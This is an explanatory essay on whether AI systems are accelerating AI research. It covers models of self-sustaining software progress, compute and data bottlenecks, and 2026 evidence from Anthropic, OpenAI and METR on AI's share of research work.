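The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that much of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Early language models learned mostly from raw web pages. Developers now spend heavily on examples and environments for the particular skills they want, and Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, has had more than $1 billion in revenue. Epoch AI's essay calls the argument persuasive, but notes that some studies still show very fast gains despite attempts to exclude distilled models and synthetic data.

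A small project called nanochat illustrates how the different sources can combine. It matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 for the original in 2019, a 600-fold reduction. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests this rough breakdown:

| Source | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|
| Better data | 8× |
| Cheaper hardware | 6× |
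| Better learning algorithms | 5× |
| Better use of the hardware | 2.5× |

The breakdown is a guess, not an experimental result, but it suggests that large savings don't require a dramatic new algorithm. If it is right, cheaper hardware explains part of the 600-fold reduction, and everything else explains a factor of 100, or about 1.9× a year over seven years.

The source of a gain affects how long it might last. Gains from transformers at larger scale depend on developers continuing to expand their training runs. Gains from better data depend on experts, environments and good models to generate examples, and may be concentrated in the skills developers have chosen to train. New algorithms that work equally well at any scale would not depend on larger training runs or better data, but evidence from Gundlach and colleagues indicates that they have contributed much less than the headline rate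 suggests. A forecaster who extends a trend of 3× a year needs to know which of these gains will continue.

### Where the factory comparison fails

A developer can copy a trained model in minutes for almost nothing, so the number of working copies depends on how many chips are available to run them. Making the training process 20 per cent more efficient therefore produces a cheaper or better model rather than 20 per cent more models, whereas the same improvement in making robots might produce 20 per cent more robots.

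If each running copy of a model needs eight chips, the 60,000 chips in the earlier example could run 7,500 copies as soon as training ended. A robot factory has no real equivalent, because its assembly lines can't do the work of the robots they build. If engineers then got each copy to run on four chips, the same hardware could run 15,000. Like the software update for farm robots, this would take effect without anyone having to build anything.

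AI chips can easily switch between making models and running them. According to its filing, Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". A chip can be used for an experiment in the morning and for serving customers in the afternoon, but not for both at once. Anthropic also reports that customer demand has consistently exceeded the compute available, so serving more customers can mean doing less research, at least until more chips arrive.

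Getting more chips takes time. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total supply of AI chips grows by about 3.3× a year, doubling every seven months. That growth depends on a chain of factories that a training method can't replace. Nvidia designs many of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, and TSMC depends on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML to print the chips' finest patterns. ASML buys the mirrors for its most advanced machines from Zeiss in Germany.

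The supply of chips limits how many copies of a model can run, much as the supply of precision gears limits how many humanoid robots can be built. A laboratory that discovered a much better training method could put the resulting model on every chip it has, but running twice as many copies at the same efficiency would still require twice as many chips.

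## When AI systems improve their own production

As soon as a laboratory finishes training a model, it can put thousands of copies to work on the next one. In 1965, I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

Cunningham and colleagues point out that Good's conclusion doesn't follow. A better machine is a better designer, but the machine it has to improve on is also better, and may be harder to improve. Progress speeds up only if the designers improve faster than the work gets harder.

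Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate this with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The discoveries in its first two papers halve the computation needed to run it, so the same chips can now run two researchers. Doubling efficiency again takes more than two papers. The table compares a field where each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last with a field where it takes one and a half times as many.

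| Doubling | Papers needed, if they triple | Time taken | Papers needed, if they rise by half | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

Two hypothetical fields each double their number of researchers at every step, and in both, each step takes more work than the last. The first step takes two months. If the work triples each time, progress slows down despite the added researchers. If the work exactly doubles, every step takes two months. If the work rises by half, progress speeds up, and the arithmetic gives an infinite number of doublings within eight months, though real chips would impose a limit before then.

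### The core loop

Cunningham and colleagues build a more general version of this model. When researchers halve the computation needed to reach a given capability, the laboratory can train on its existing chips as if it had twice as many, so its next model is more capable. A more capable model contributes more to research, perhaps by writing better code or suggesting better experiments. Cunningham and colleagues combine this contribution with the work of human researchers and the computation used for experiments into a single quantity, which they call research effort. More research effort improves efficiency further, and the cycle repeats.

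Each link in the loop has an elasticity. Let c be the percentage rise in capability from a 1 per cent rise in efficiency, e the percentage rise in research effort from a 1 per cent rise in capability, and q the percentage rise in the flow of new improvements from a 1 per cent rise in research effort. Past discoveries also affect the flow directly, usually by leaving harder problems behind. Call the elasticity for that effect p, which is 1 − β in the Jones formula. Progress accelerates without any growth in staff or chips if:

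p + q × e × c > 1

Estimates for traditional industries put p well below 1. In that case, subtracting p from both sides and dividing by 1 − p gives:

q / (1 − p) × e × c > 1

The first term, q / (1 − p), is the return to research. It is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises if research effort rises by 1 per cent and stays there, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is therefore that the product of the return to research, the response of research effort to capability, and the response of capability to efficiency is greater than 1.

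Suppose, for illustration, that the return to research is 1.5 and capability rises one for one with efficiency. If a 1 per cent gain in capability adds 0.5 per cent to research effort, the product is 1.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. A discovery that raises efficiency by 1 per cent then leads to a further gain of 0.75 per cent, then 0.56 per cent, and so on, for a total of 4 per cent. If research effort rises by 0.8 per cent instead, the product is 1.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, and each gain leads to a larger one.

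With a loop of 0.75, steady growth in a laboratory's staff and chips would eventually make algorithmic progress four times as fast as the same growth would without the loop. But if the staff and chips stopped growing, progress would slow down.

Meeting the condition also doesn't require full automation, since AI systems could pass the threshold while people still did some of the research. Full automation wouldn't guarantee acceleration either, because the return to research could be too low.

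### An estimate of 9 per cent

Cunningham and colleagues also try to find out whether AI research passes this test today. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale.

One estimate of the return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. A 2024 estimate puts the efficiency gain at threefold a year. Research effort seems to have grown at about the same pace, since staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold. That gives a return of about 1.

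To estimate how capability responds to efficiency, they use the rise in the index with training compute, which is about 15 points for each tenfold increase. They assume that a tenfold gain in efficiency would have the same effect, and define capability so that each point on the index is an equal proportional gain in capability. In these units, the response is about 6.5.

The product exceeds 1 if one extra point on the index raises research effort by more than 1 / 6.5, or about 15 per cent. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research that much more productive.

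Nobody has measured the actual figure directly, so Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate it from the previous year or so. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its programming agent, Claude Code. Studies at that time hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster, and one well-known study found that it slowed them down. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, which makes the product of the three terms about 0.56. At 15 per cent a point, the engineers would have become more than nine times as productive.

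The true figure could easily be lower than 9 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gains, and faster engineering doesn't speed up research by the same amount, because research also needs experiments.

But 9 per cent is an average, and the return per point is probably rising. If the first eight points made engineers 1.2 times as productive and the last eight made them a further 3.3 times as productive, the total would still be about fourfold, but the recent gain would be about 15 per cent a point, right at the threshold.

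The threshold is no more certain than the estimate. The next table shows how the threshold changes with the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, with the rest of the calculation unchanged. All four growth rates come from estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Research gain needed per point |
|---|---|
| 1.5× | 42% |
| 3× | 15% |
| 3.5× | 13% |
| 10× | 7% |

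If efficiency improves tenfold each year, 9 per cent is already enough. But research effort may also have grown much faster than threefold in recent years, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is too weak for self-sustaining acceleration but is getting stronger. That is a fair reading of their central figures, but they are too imprecise to rule out the opposite conclusion.

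Even if the loop passed the threshold, it might later fall back below it. Any part of training that AI systems couldn't improve would eventually limit the gains, like the engineers' remaining tenth of the work in the chip-design example. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect larger gains in work where it is easy to check whether a change has worked, such as making a model run faster, than in designing new kinds of network.

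### Fast progress without amplification

It might seem easier to skip these estimates and simply watch how fast AI improves. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, explains why this wouldn't work. His model uses a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections:

R = (boost to research × share that gets through) / rise in difficulty

The boost is how much a small gain in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research. Only part of the boost reaches the next model, because some ideas fail in testing and others wait for someone to review them. The rise in difficulty is how much productivity falls because the same gain has used up some of the easier discoveries. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

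For example, suppose a new model could make research 10 per cent more productive, but only 60 per cent of that benefit reaches its successor, while further progress becomes 8 per cent harder. R is then 6 / 8, or 0.75. If the laboratory tested and adopted good ideas more efficiently, so that 90 per cent of the benefit reached the successor, R would rise to 9 / 8, or about 1.13, and cross the threshold without a more intelligent model.

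Burtsev notes that this condition is closely related to the one in Cunningham and colleagues' model. His main addition is time. Suppose a laboratory is slightly ahead of where it would otherwise have been, and let L be the size of that lead. In his model, the lead changes at the rate:

dL/dt = v × [g × L(t − τ) − h × L(t)]

Here v is the current speed of progress, g is the boost that takes effect, h is the rise in difficulty, τ is the delay before a gain improves research, and R is g / h.

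Doubling the laboratory's budget might double v. But v multiplies both terms in the brackets, so the laboratory would benefit from its discoveries twice as fast and also run out of easy ones twice as fast. Whether the lead grows or shrinks still depends on whether g is larger than h. A laboratory with enough money and chips could therefore make very rapid progress with an R well below 1, while another with an R just above 1 could look ordinary because its gains would grow slowly at first.

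The delay also limits the speed of amplification. However large v becomes, the lead can't grow faster than the rate ln(R) / τ, or a factor of R per cycle. If R is 1.2 and a cycle takes six months, the lead can grow by at most 44 per cent a year, no matter how many researchers the laboratory has. If the cycle took three months, the lead could roughly double each year.

Burtsev also simulates progress that has a ceiling, such as the best that one kind of AI can do. Improvements get harder to find as the ceiling approaches, so R eventually falls below 1 no matter how strong the loop was. A major discovery could raise the ceiling and start another episode.

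| Feedback from AI to research | Years to reach half of the ceiling | Years to reach 80% of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 96 |
| R always below 1 | 21 | 74 |
| R briefly above 1 | 13 | 25 |
| R far above 1 for most of the way | 4.5 | 5 |

Burtsev chose 24 years to match surveys of when experts expect human-level AI, and chose the other settings to produce different kinds of behaviour, so these numbers aren't forecasts. In the second row, feedback that never comes close to amplifying itself still brings the later milestone forward by 22 years.

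### Two laboratories

Laboratories learn from each other's papers, hire each other's staff and use each other's AI models. In Burtsev's model, this sharing can cause a group of laboratories to cross the threshold even if none of them would cross it alone.

Suppose there are two laboratories. In each, a gain of 1 unit leads to a further gain of 0.7 units in its own next cycle, so each laboratory's R is below 1. But the same gain also gives the other laboratory 0.4 units. If both start with a gain of 1, each gains 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 in the next cycle and 1.21 in the one after. If only one makes the first discovery, it gains 0.7 in the next cycle and its rival gains 0.4, which again adds up to 1.1.

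Anyone who studied just one of these laboratories and counted only the gains from its own work would conclude that its progress was bound to fade. The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues partly has this weakness, because its estimate of the gain from AI comes from a single company.

Nobody knows how much real laboratories gain from each other. A discovery helps a rival only if the rival hasn't already made it, so two laboratories that pursue the same ideas in secret would have a low cross term. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, three laboratories that share freely take 2.8 years to go from 50 to 80 per cent of the ceiling, while three secretive ones take 6.1 years, even though the sharing laboratories put 20 per cent less effort into research. Burtsev chose the amount of sharing himself, so the scenario illustrates the mechanism but isn't evidence about real laboratories.

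### The case for acceleration on fixed hardware

Eth and Davidson ask what would happen if AI systems could do every task in AI research and the supply of chips then stopped growing. If progress kept accelerating under those conditions, they would call it a software intelligence explosion.

In 2025, Eth and Davidson estimated that the chips needed to train a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and that this would rise to many millions within a few years. The first fully automated researchers might do much less work than those numbers suggest. If a system had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. But Eth and Davidson also estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency about every six months, so the computing power needed for that thinking would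 soon fall.

Whether progress then accelerates depends on r, the number of times software doubles when total research effort to date doubles. This is essentially the return to research in Cunningham and colleagues' condition. Eth and Davidson don't need the other two terms because they assume AI does all the research, and they define a doubling of software as any improvement that helps research as much as running twice as many AI researchers would.

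Suppose the first doubling takes a month. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the one before, and software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. If r is 3, each doubling takes 37 per cent less time than the one before, so the next three take 19, 12 and 8 days.

Researchers can estimate r from the past by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the number of people working on it grew. Eth and Davidson collected these estimates, most of them by Epoch AI:

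| Type of software | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, used for planning problems | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, by amount of data needed | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

They consider image recognition the most relevant, but its uncertainty range is 0.8 to 2.4. The figure for algorithms in general has the weakest support. It comes from comparing a typical yearly improvement of 28 per cent with growth of about 7 per cent a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees.

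Eth and Davidson then adjust for what these estimates leave out. Better post-training could raise r by up to a factor of two, and new capabilities might double it again, so their best guess becomes 1 to 4. They cut this to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of chips. They put the probability of a software intelligence explosion at 30 to 60 per cent if the chip supply stays fixed and nobody intervenes.

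The adjustments are judgements, and each is large enough to move r from one side of 1 to the other. In his newsletter essay for Epoch AI, Ho argues that earlier analyses erred in both directions. Some assumed that software improves only threefold a year. That may be too slow, in which case their estimates of r are too low. Nearly all ignored the possibility that new algorithms work well only in large training runs, which would make an explosion less likely. Ho doesn't reach a firm view on the net effect.

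Any acceleration would eventually end, because a fixed set of chips can support only a limited level of capability. Eth and Davidson argue that this limit is probably far above human level. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations between birth and age 30. The largest training runs of early 2025 used nearly 100 times as many, so training could probably become much more efficient. The comparison relies on an uncertain estimate of the brain's computing power, but it is a good reason to doubt that progress would stop just above the level of human researchers.

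### Running out of experiments

The strongest objection to a software explosion is that researchers need chips as well as ideas. If a laboratory had a million automated researchers but no additional chips, most of them might spend their time waiting to run experiments.

Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computation each experiment needs. If it took half as much computation to train a model of a given size, the same chips could test twice as many ideas. Automated researchers could also catch mistakes before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and concentrate on improvements that need little computation, such as better prompts. They might also learn more from small tests. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computation.

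Greater efficiency won't let developers run more experiments if the computation needed for an informative experiment grows just as fast. Eth and Davidson acknowledge this problem. Once the best models are far larger than today's, developers may learn little about them from tests on small models. Developers already find that some changes work only at small scale.

Economists want to know how easily extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the only attempt to estimate this from laboratories' spending was inconclusive.

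A related objection concerns the final training run. As Gundlach and colleagues found, much of the measured gain from better algorithms appears only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version with a simple formula, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose T stays at 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A from 100 to 1,000 has no effect. Further improvements to the algorithms would not help until the laboratory had more chips.

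Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a possible answer to this objection. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because their employers kept paying for larger runs. If compute stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university researchers with few chips already do. That seems plausible, but such algorithms may not exist. The evidence for the objection is also disputed. Cunningham and colleagues say Gundlach and colleagues showed the effect of scale "conclusively", while Ho calls the evidence for a compute bottleneck shaky.

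In practice, the number of chips probably wouldn't stay fixed. Better models bring in revenue, which developers use to buy more chips. This second loop is slower because chips and data centres take time to build, but it would weaken both objections over time.

### Data, and knowing what is good

Better algorithms may also help little without better data. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what could follow human-level AI, cites a forecast that developers will run out of high-quality text later this decade. Repeatedly training a model on its own unfiltered output can make the model worse.

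A model can produce better training data if it has more time to think. It can try a problem many times and keep the best answers, and a successor trained on them can then give answers of that quality straight away. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go in a similar way, by playing against itself. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI systems could help design new training environments. They think filtering web text, by contrast, gave only a one-time boost.

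The rules of chess determine who has won, which gave AlphaZero an advantage that AI researchers lack. Mathematics and programming often have similar checks. It is much harder to tell which of two research programmes will be more fruitful, or whether a model is more intelligent in general or just better at a particular test. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and warn that self-improvement could stall or go wrong without a solution. AI systems can help to write and mark tests, but nobody yet knows how to do this reliably for abilities beyond human level. More synthetic data won't solve the problem, because developers still need a way to tell which data is good.

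### Waiting for the next model

Training also takes time. If each generation of AI needed a two-month training run before it could start work on the next, there could be at most six generations a year, however capable each one was.

Eth and Davidson think training runs could get shorter. A laboratory that made training 30 times as efficient could cut a run to a third of its length and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a better model. If the first run took two months and each later run took 90 per cent as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months, or into eight months if each took 75 per cent as long.

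Efficiency gains used to shorten training runs can't also be used to make the model better. For an explosion, r would have to stay above 1 while the runs kept getting shorter. Davidson has estimated that the need for retraining would make the transition from the first fully automated AI researchers to strongly superhuman AI one to three times as long.

Burtsev's speed limit depends on the delay between one improvement and the next, which he holds constant in his main scenarios. This makes the limit look stricter, because it would keep rising if cycles could keep getting shorter. But the delay includes testing the new model and putting it to use, so faster training would shorten only part of it. A laboratory that skipped the testing might build on a mistake.

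### The last human tasks

Eth and Davidson assume from the start that AI can do every research task. Until it can, people have to do the rest, such as deciding which questions are worth asking. Researchers often call this ability "taste", and Cunningham and colleagues list AI's lack of it among the reasons human labour could hold back the loop.

Eth and Davidson reply that people would move to the tasks that still needed them. If AI did 95 per cent of the work, human researchers could spend all their time on the remaining 5 per cent, which would get 20 times as much human attention. The speed-up could not exceed 20 times until AI took over more of the tasks. Reaching that limit would require every researcher to be equally suited to the remaining work. If only a few people in a laboratory have good research taste, freeing everyone else from programming won't produce 20 times as many good decisions.

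Early evidence suggests that AI systems stop finding improvements sooner than people do. Cunningham and colleagues report an experiment by METR in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found some improvements very cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed, but their returns fell much more slowly as spending rose. The agents' results come from a single run on one narrow task, so they are weak evidence of how later models would do.

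Cunningham and colleagues propose a more direct way to find out what limits research. A laboratory could randomly give some teams more researchers and others more chips, then compare their progress. They admit this would be expensive and suggest using AI agents instead of the extra researchers. An even cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster their teams would go with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

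## How much AI research AI systems now do

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much of their own research AI systems do. Some figures are shares of the work, such as the percentage of new code that a model wrote. Others measure the speed-up on a single task. Forecasters mostly need to know how quickly a laboratory's models improve, and that pace can barely change even when the laboratory reports a very high share or a very large speed-up on one task.

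Suppose a research project takes 100 hours and AI speeds up 80 hours of the work tenfold. Those 80 hours shrink to 8 and the other 20 stay the same, so the project takes 28 hours, which is about 3.6 times as fast. The share of time spent on work that AI didn't speed up rises from 20 to 71 per cent. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would take 20 hours, which is only five times as fast.

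People may also have to check the AI's work. If checking took 12 hours, the project would take 40 hours and the speed-up would fall to 2.5 times. If the AI worked no faster than the people it replaced, the project would still take 100 hours, though it might cost less. So when AI does 80 per cent of the work, the speed-up can be anywhere from none to fivefold.

### Four fifths of the code

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged into its codebase in May 2026. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released its programming agent, the figure was in the low single digits.

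The figure is a share of the lines that go into production. Anthropic considers it conservative because its method for identifying Claude's lines misses some and because other software generated part of the rest. The company's leaders have put the share at 90 per cent or more if it includes scripts and experimental code.

Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines, not their quality.

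Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has analysed the eightfold figure in a personal capacity, and the discussion of his post includes a check on it. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time writing code and half on everything else, and each project needs a fixed amount of both. If writing code became instant, they could spend all their time on everything else and finish twice as many projects, which would produce twice as much code. So if they now produce eight times as much, either AI also sped up the other work or each project contains at least four times as much code.

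Some of the extra code does work that nobody would have done before. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic didn't gain four years of research from them, because it would never have had an engineer spend four years on that problem.

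Human code review also became a bottleneck at Anthropic as its engineers produced more code. Claude now reviews proposed changes too, and Anthropic found that this automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Employees also come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

### One task at a time

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

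Because every model starts from the same code, the test is good evidence that Claude has improved at this kind of work. But Anthropic warns against treating the result as a speed-up in real training, because the result depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Suppose a laboratory spent a tenth of its time waiting for code like this to run. Making the code 3 times as fast would speed up the whole programme by 7 per cent, and making it 52 times as fast would do so by 11 per cent.

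Anthropic also gave Claude agents the more open-ended problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The worst expected result was the weak model's own performance, and the best was the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap between these two results in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computation.

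The agents designed every experiment themselves, so they did more than write code. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the solution didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen the better step. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026.

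This comparison favours the models, because Anthropic picked moments when the person had made a poor choice. In another 127 cases, where the person's next step was strong, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time. Claude could therefore give a useful second opinion to a researcher who is stuck, but a laboratory that always followed its advice might replace many good decisions with worse ones.

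Anthropic argues that good judgement matters less than it seems, because big ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart and most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It concludes that AI progress would keep compounding even if Claude never learned to choose research directions well. The argument supports a large speed-up but not an unlimited one, because people would still do part of the work at their old speed.

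### Work that Claude "leads"

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale Epoch AI designed, from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

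Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from internal records, including Slack messages. It acknowledges that there is no standard method and that having AI systems evaluate AI's work carries risk, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

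AI's share of the work can also rise without AI taking over anything that people used to do. Suppose a laboratory completes 100 pieces of work a week, all led by people, and then has an AI system lead 35 more that would not otherwise have been done. AI now leads 35 of 135, or 26 per cent, while people still lead 100. Anthropic's engineers do use Claude for work that wouldn't otherwise have happened, so this probably explains part of the rise.

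Even if Claude did 26 per cent of the original work instantly, the whole programme would go only 1.35 times as fast, assuming nothing else changed. Any larger speed-up would have to come from work that people still lead with Claude's help.

In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. This figure measures how much labour is available but not how much of it is useful.

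OpenAI made a similar claim in September 2026. *Research acceleration* announced that, by OpenAI's own measurements, the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set OpenAI's research priorities. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

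The time such a system saves depends on the help it needs. A one-minute correction hardly matters if someone is there to make it, but an agent that gets stuck in the evening may do nothing until morning. A researcher can also supervise fewer agents if each might need attention at any time.

AI could also do nearly all the measurable work on a project without producing a usable result. If AI agents wrote all the code for a study and ran every experiment, but experts in the field rejected the conclusions, the agents would still score 100% on an index of who wrote the code.

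### The pace at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes a system card, a document about abilities and risks, with each new model. It has reported no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI in these cards, though its recent estimates came close. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic estimated its pace at 1.5 times the earlier rate or more in the card for Claude Opus 5.5, and at 1.7 times in the card for Haiku 5.5.

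The best evidence from outside Anthropic is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It interviewed staff and saw data on training, computation and models that Anthropic hadn't released.

METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate is also about twice the earlier rate, but with a wider range of 1.3 to 3 times.

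Progress can speed up for reasons other than AI, but METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't one of them. It attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, though it is very unsure of that number. If the pace rose to 1.9 times its earlier rate, that share alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times. The same calculation gives 1.2 times at the bottom of METR's overall range and 2.6 times at the top. The central estimate therefore fits Anthropic's finding that AI hadn't doubled the pace, but the range includes a doubling.

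Anthropic also has an early-warning threshold for the risks of automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed that threshold. After reading METR's later assessment, Ajeya Cotra wrote in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

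The result surprised many people who follow the subject closely. In May 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. One reason for the difference is that METR saw scores for unreleased models. A forecaster who had scores only for public models could reasonably see a single jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting change in the trend.

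METR gives two reasons why its estimate might be too high. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If the normal rate were 20 per cent higher than the one METR used for comparison, the speed-up would be about 1.6 times, not 1.9.

A doubled pace also doesn't show that AI research has passed the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, because the pace could stay at the new level. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI may improve much faster at "narrow" abilities, such as those needed to make algorithms more efficient, than at the "broad" abilities that matter to the wider economy.

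### Twelve times as productive?

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR found. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median reported gain was about fourfold. By October, users of the company's best internal model reported an average gain of about twelvefold, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Staff had reported half that gain a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

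METR considers these answers very weak evidence. The October figure came mainly from informal polls on Slack, which people answered without much thought. Anthropic expected the true gain in March to be somewhat lower than fourfold. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) also criticized a staff survey for its sample size, coarse answers and how Anthropic framed the questions.

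But employees could be right about their own work even if the laboratory as a whole is only 1.9 times as fast. If AI made people 12 times as productive at 52 per cent of the work and no faster at the rest, the laboratory would be about 1.9 times as fast overall. The remaining 48 per cent might include waiting for experiments, reviewing code and deciding what to try. This calculation assumes that progress is proportional to the amount of work done, and 52 per cent is only the share that makes the two speed-up figures consistent. The gap could be explained just as well if employees exaggerated how much AI helps them.

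Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted many of METR's conclusions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as writing that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He noted that METR doesn't think AI can yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR's interviews support this, since staff said that most of the gain comes from using AI as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

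### What an outside test would need

Most of these figures come from companies describing themselves. Even METR had to rely on Anthropic for its data.

| Evidence | Who supplied the data | Who or what judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code | Anthropic | Anthropic's attribution software |
| Speed of training code | Anthropic | A timer and correctness checks |
| Choice of next research step | Anthropic | Claude |
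| Share of work that Claude leads | Anthropic | Claude |
| Staff productivity | Anthropic | The staff themselves |
| Automated research intern | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Pace of the whole programme | Anthropic | METR |

An assessor's access to a company's records isn't enough if nobody else can examine the evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's assessment, and METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish defended this, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that concern METR. That concern is reasonable, but the removals leave the public relying on METR's judgement. METR's researchers were also unsure how to interpret much of what they saw.

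In *When AI Builds AI*, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, says that public evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. CSET finds the existing evidence insufficient for measuring or forecasting that automation, and warns that an extreme acceleration may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out.

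An outside test would need a detailed list of research tasks that stays the same from year to year. Economists who study automation often use O*NET, an American database of about 1,000 jobs and the tasks in them. Epoch AI argues that O*NET's descriptions are far too broad for AI research and proposes a more detailed equivalent. With a fixed list, extra work like the 800 bug fixes wouldn't raise the share of research that AI does. Evaluators could then record how long each task takes from start to finish, including human corrections, review and failed attempts.

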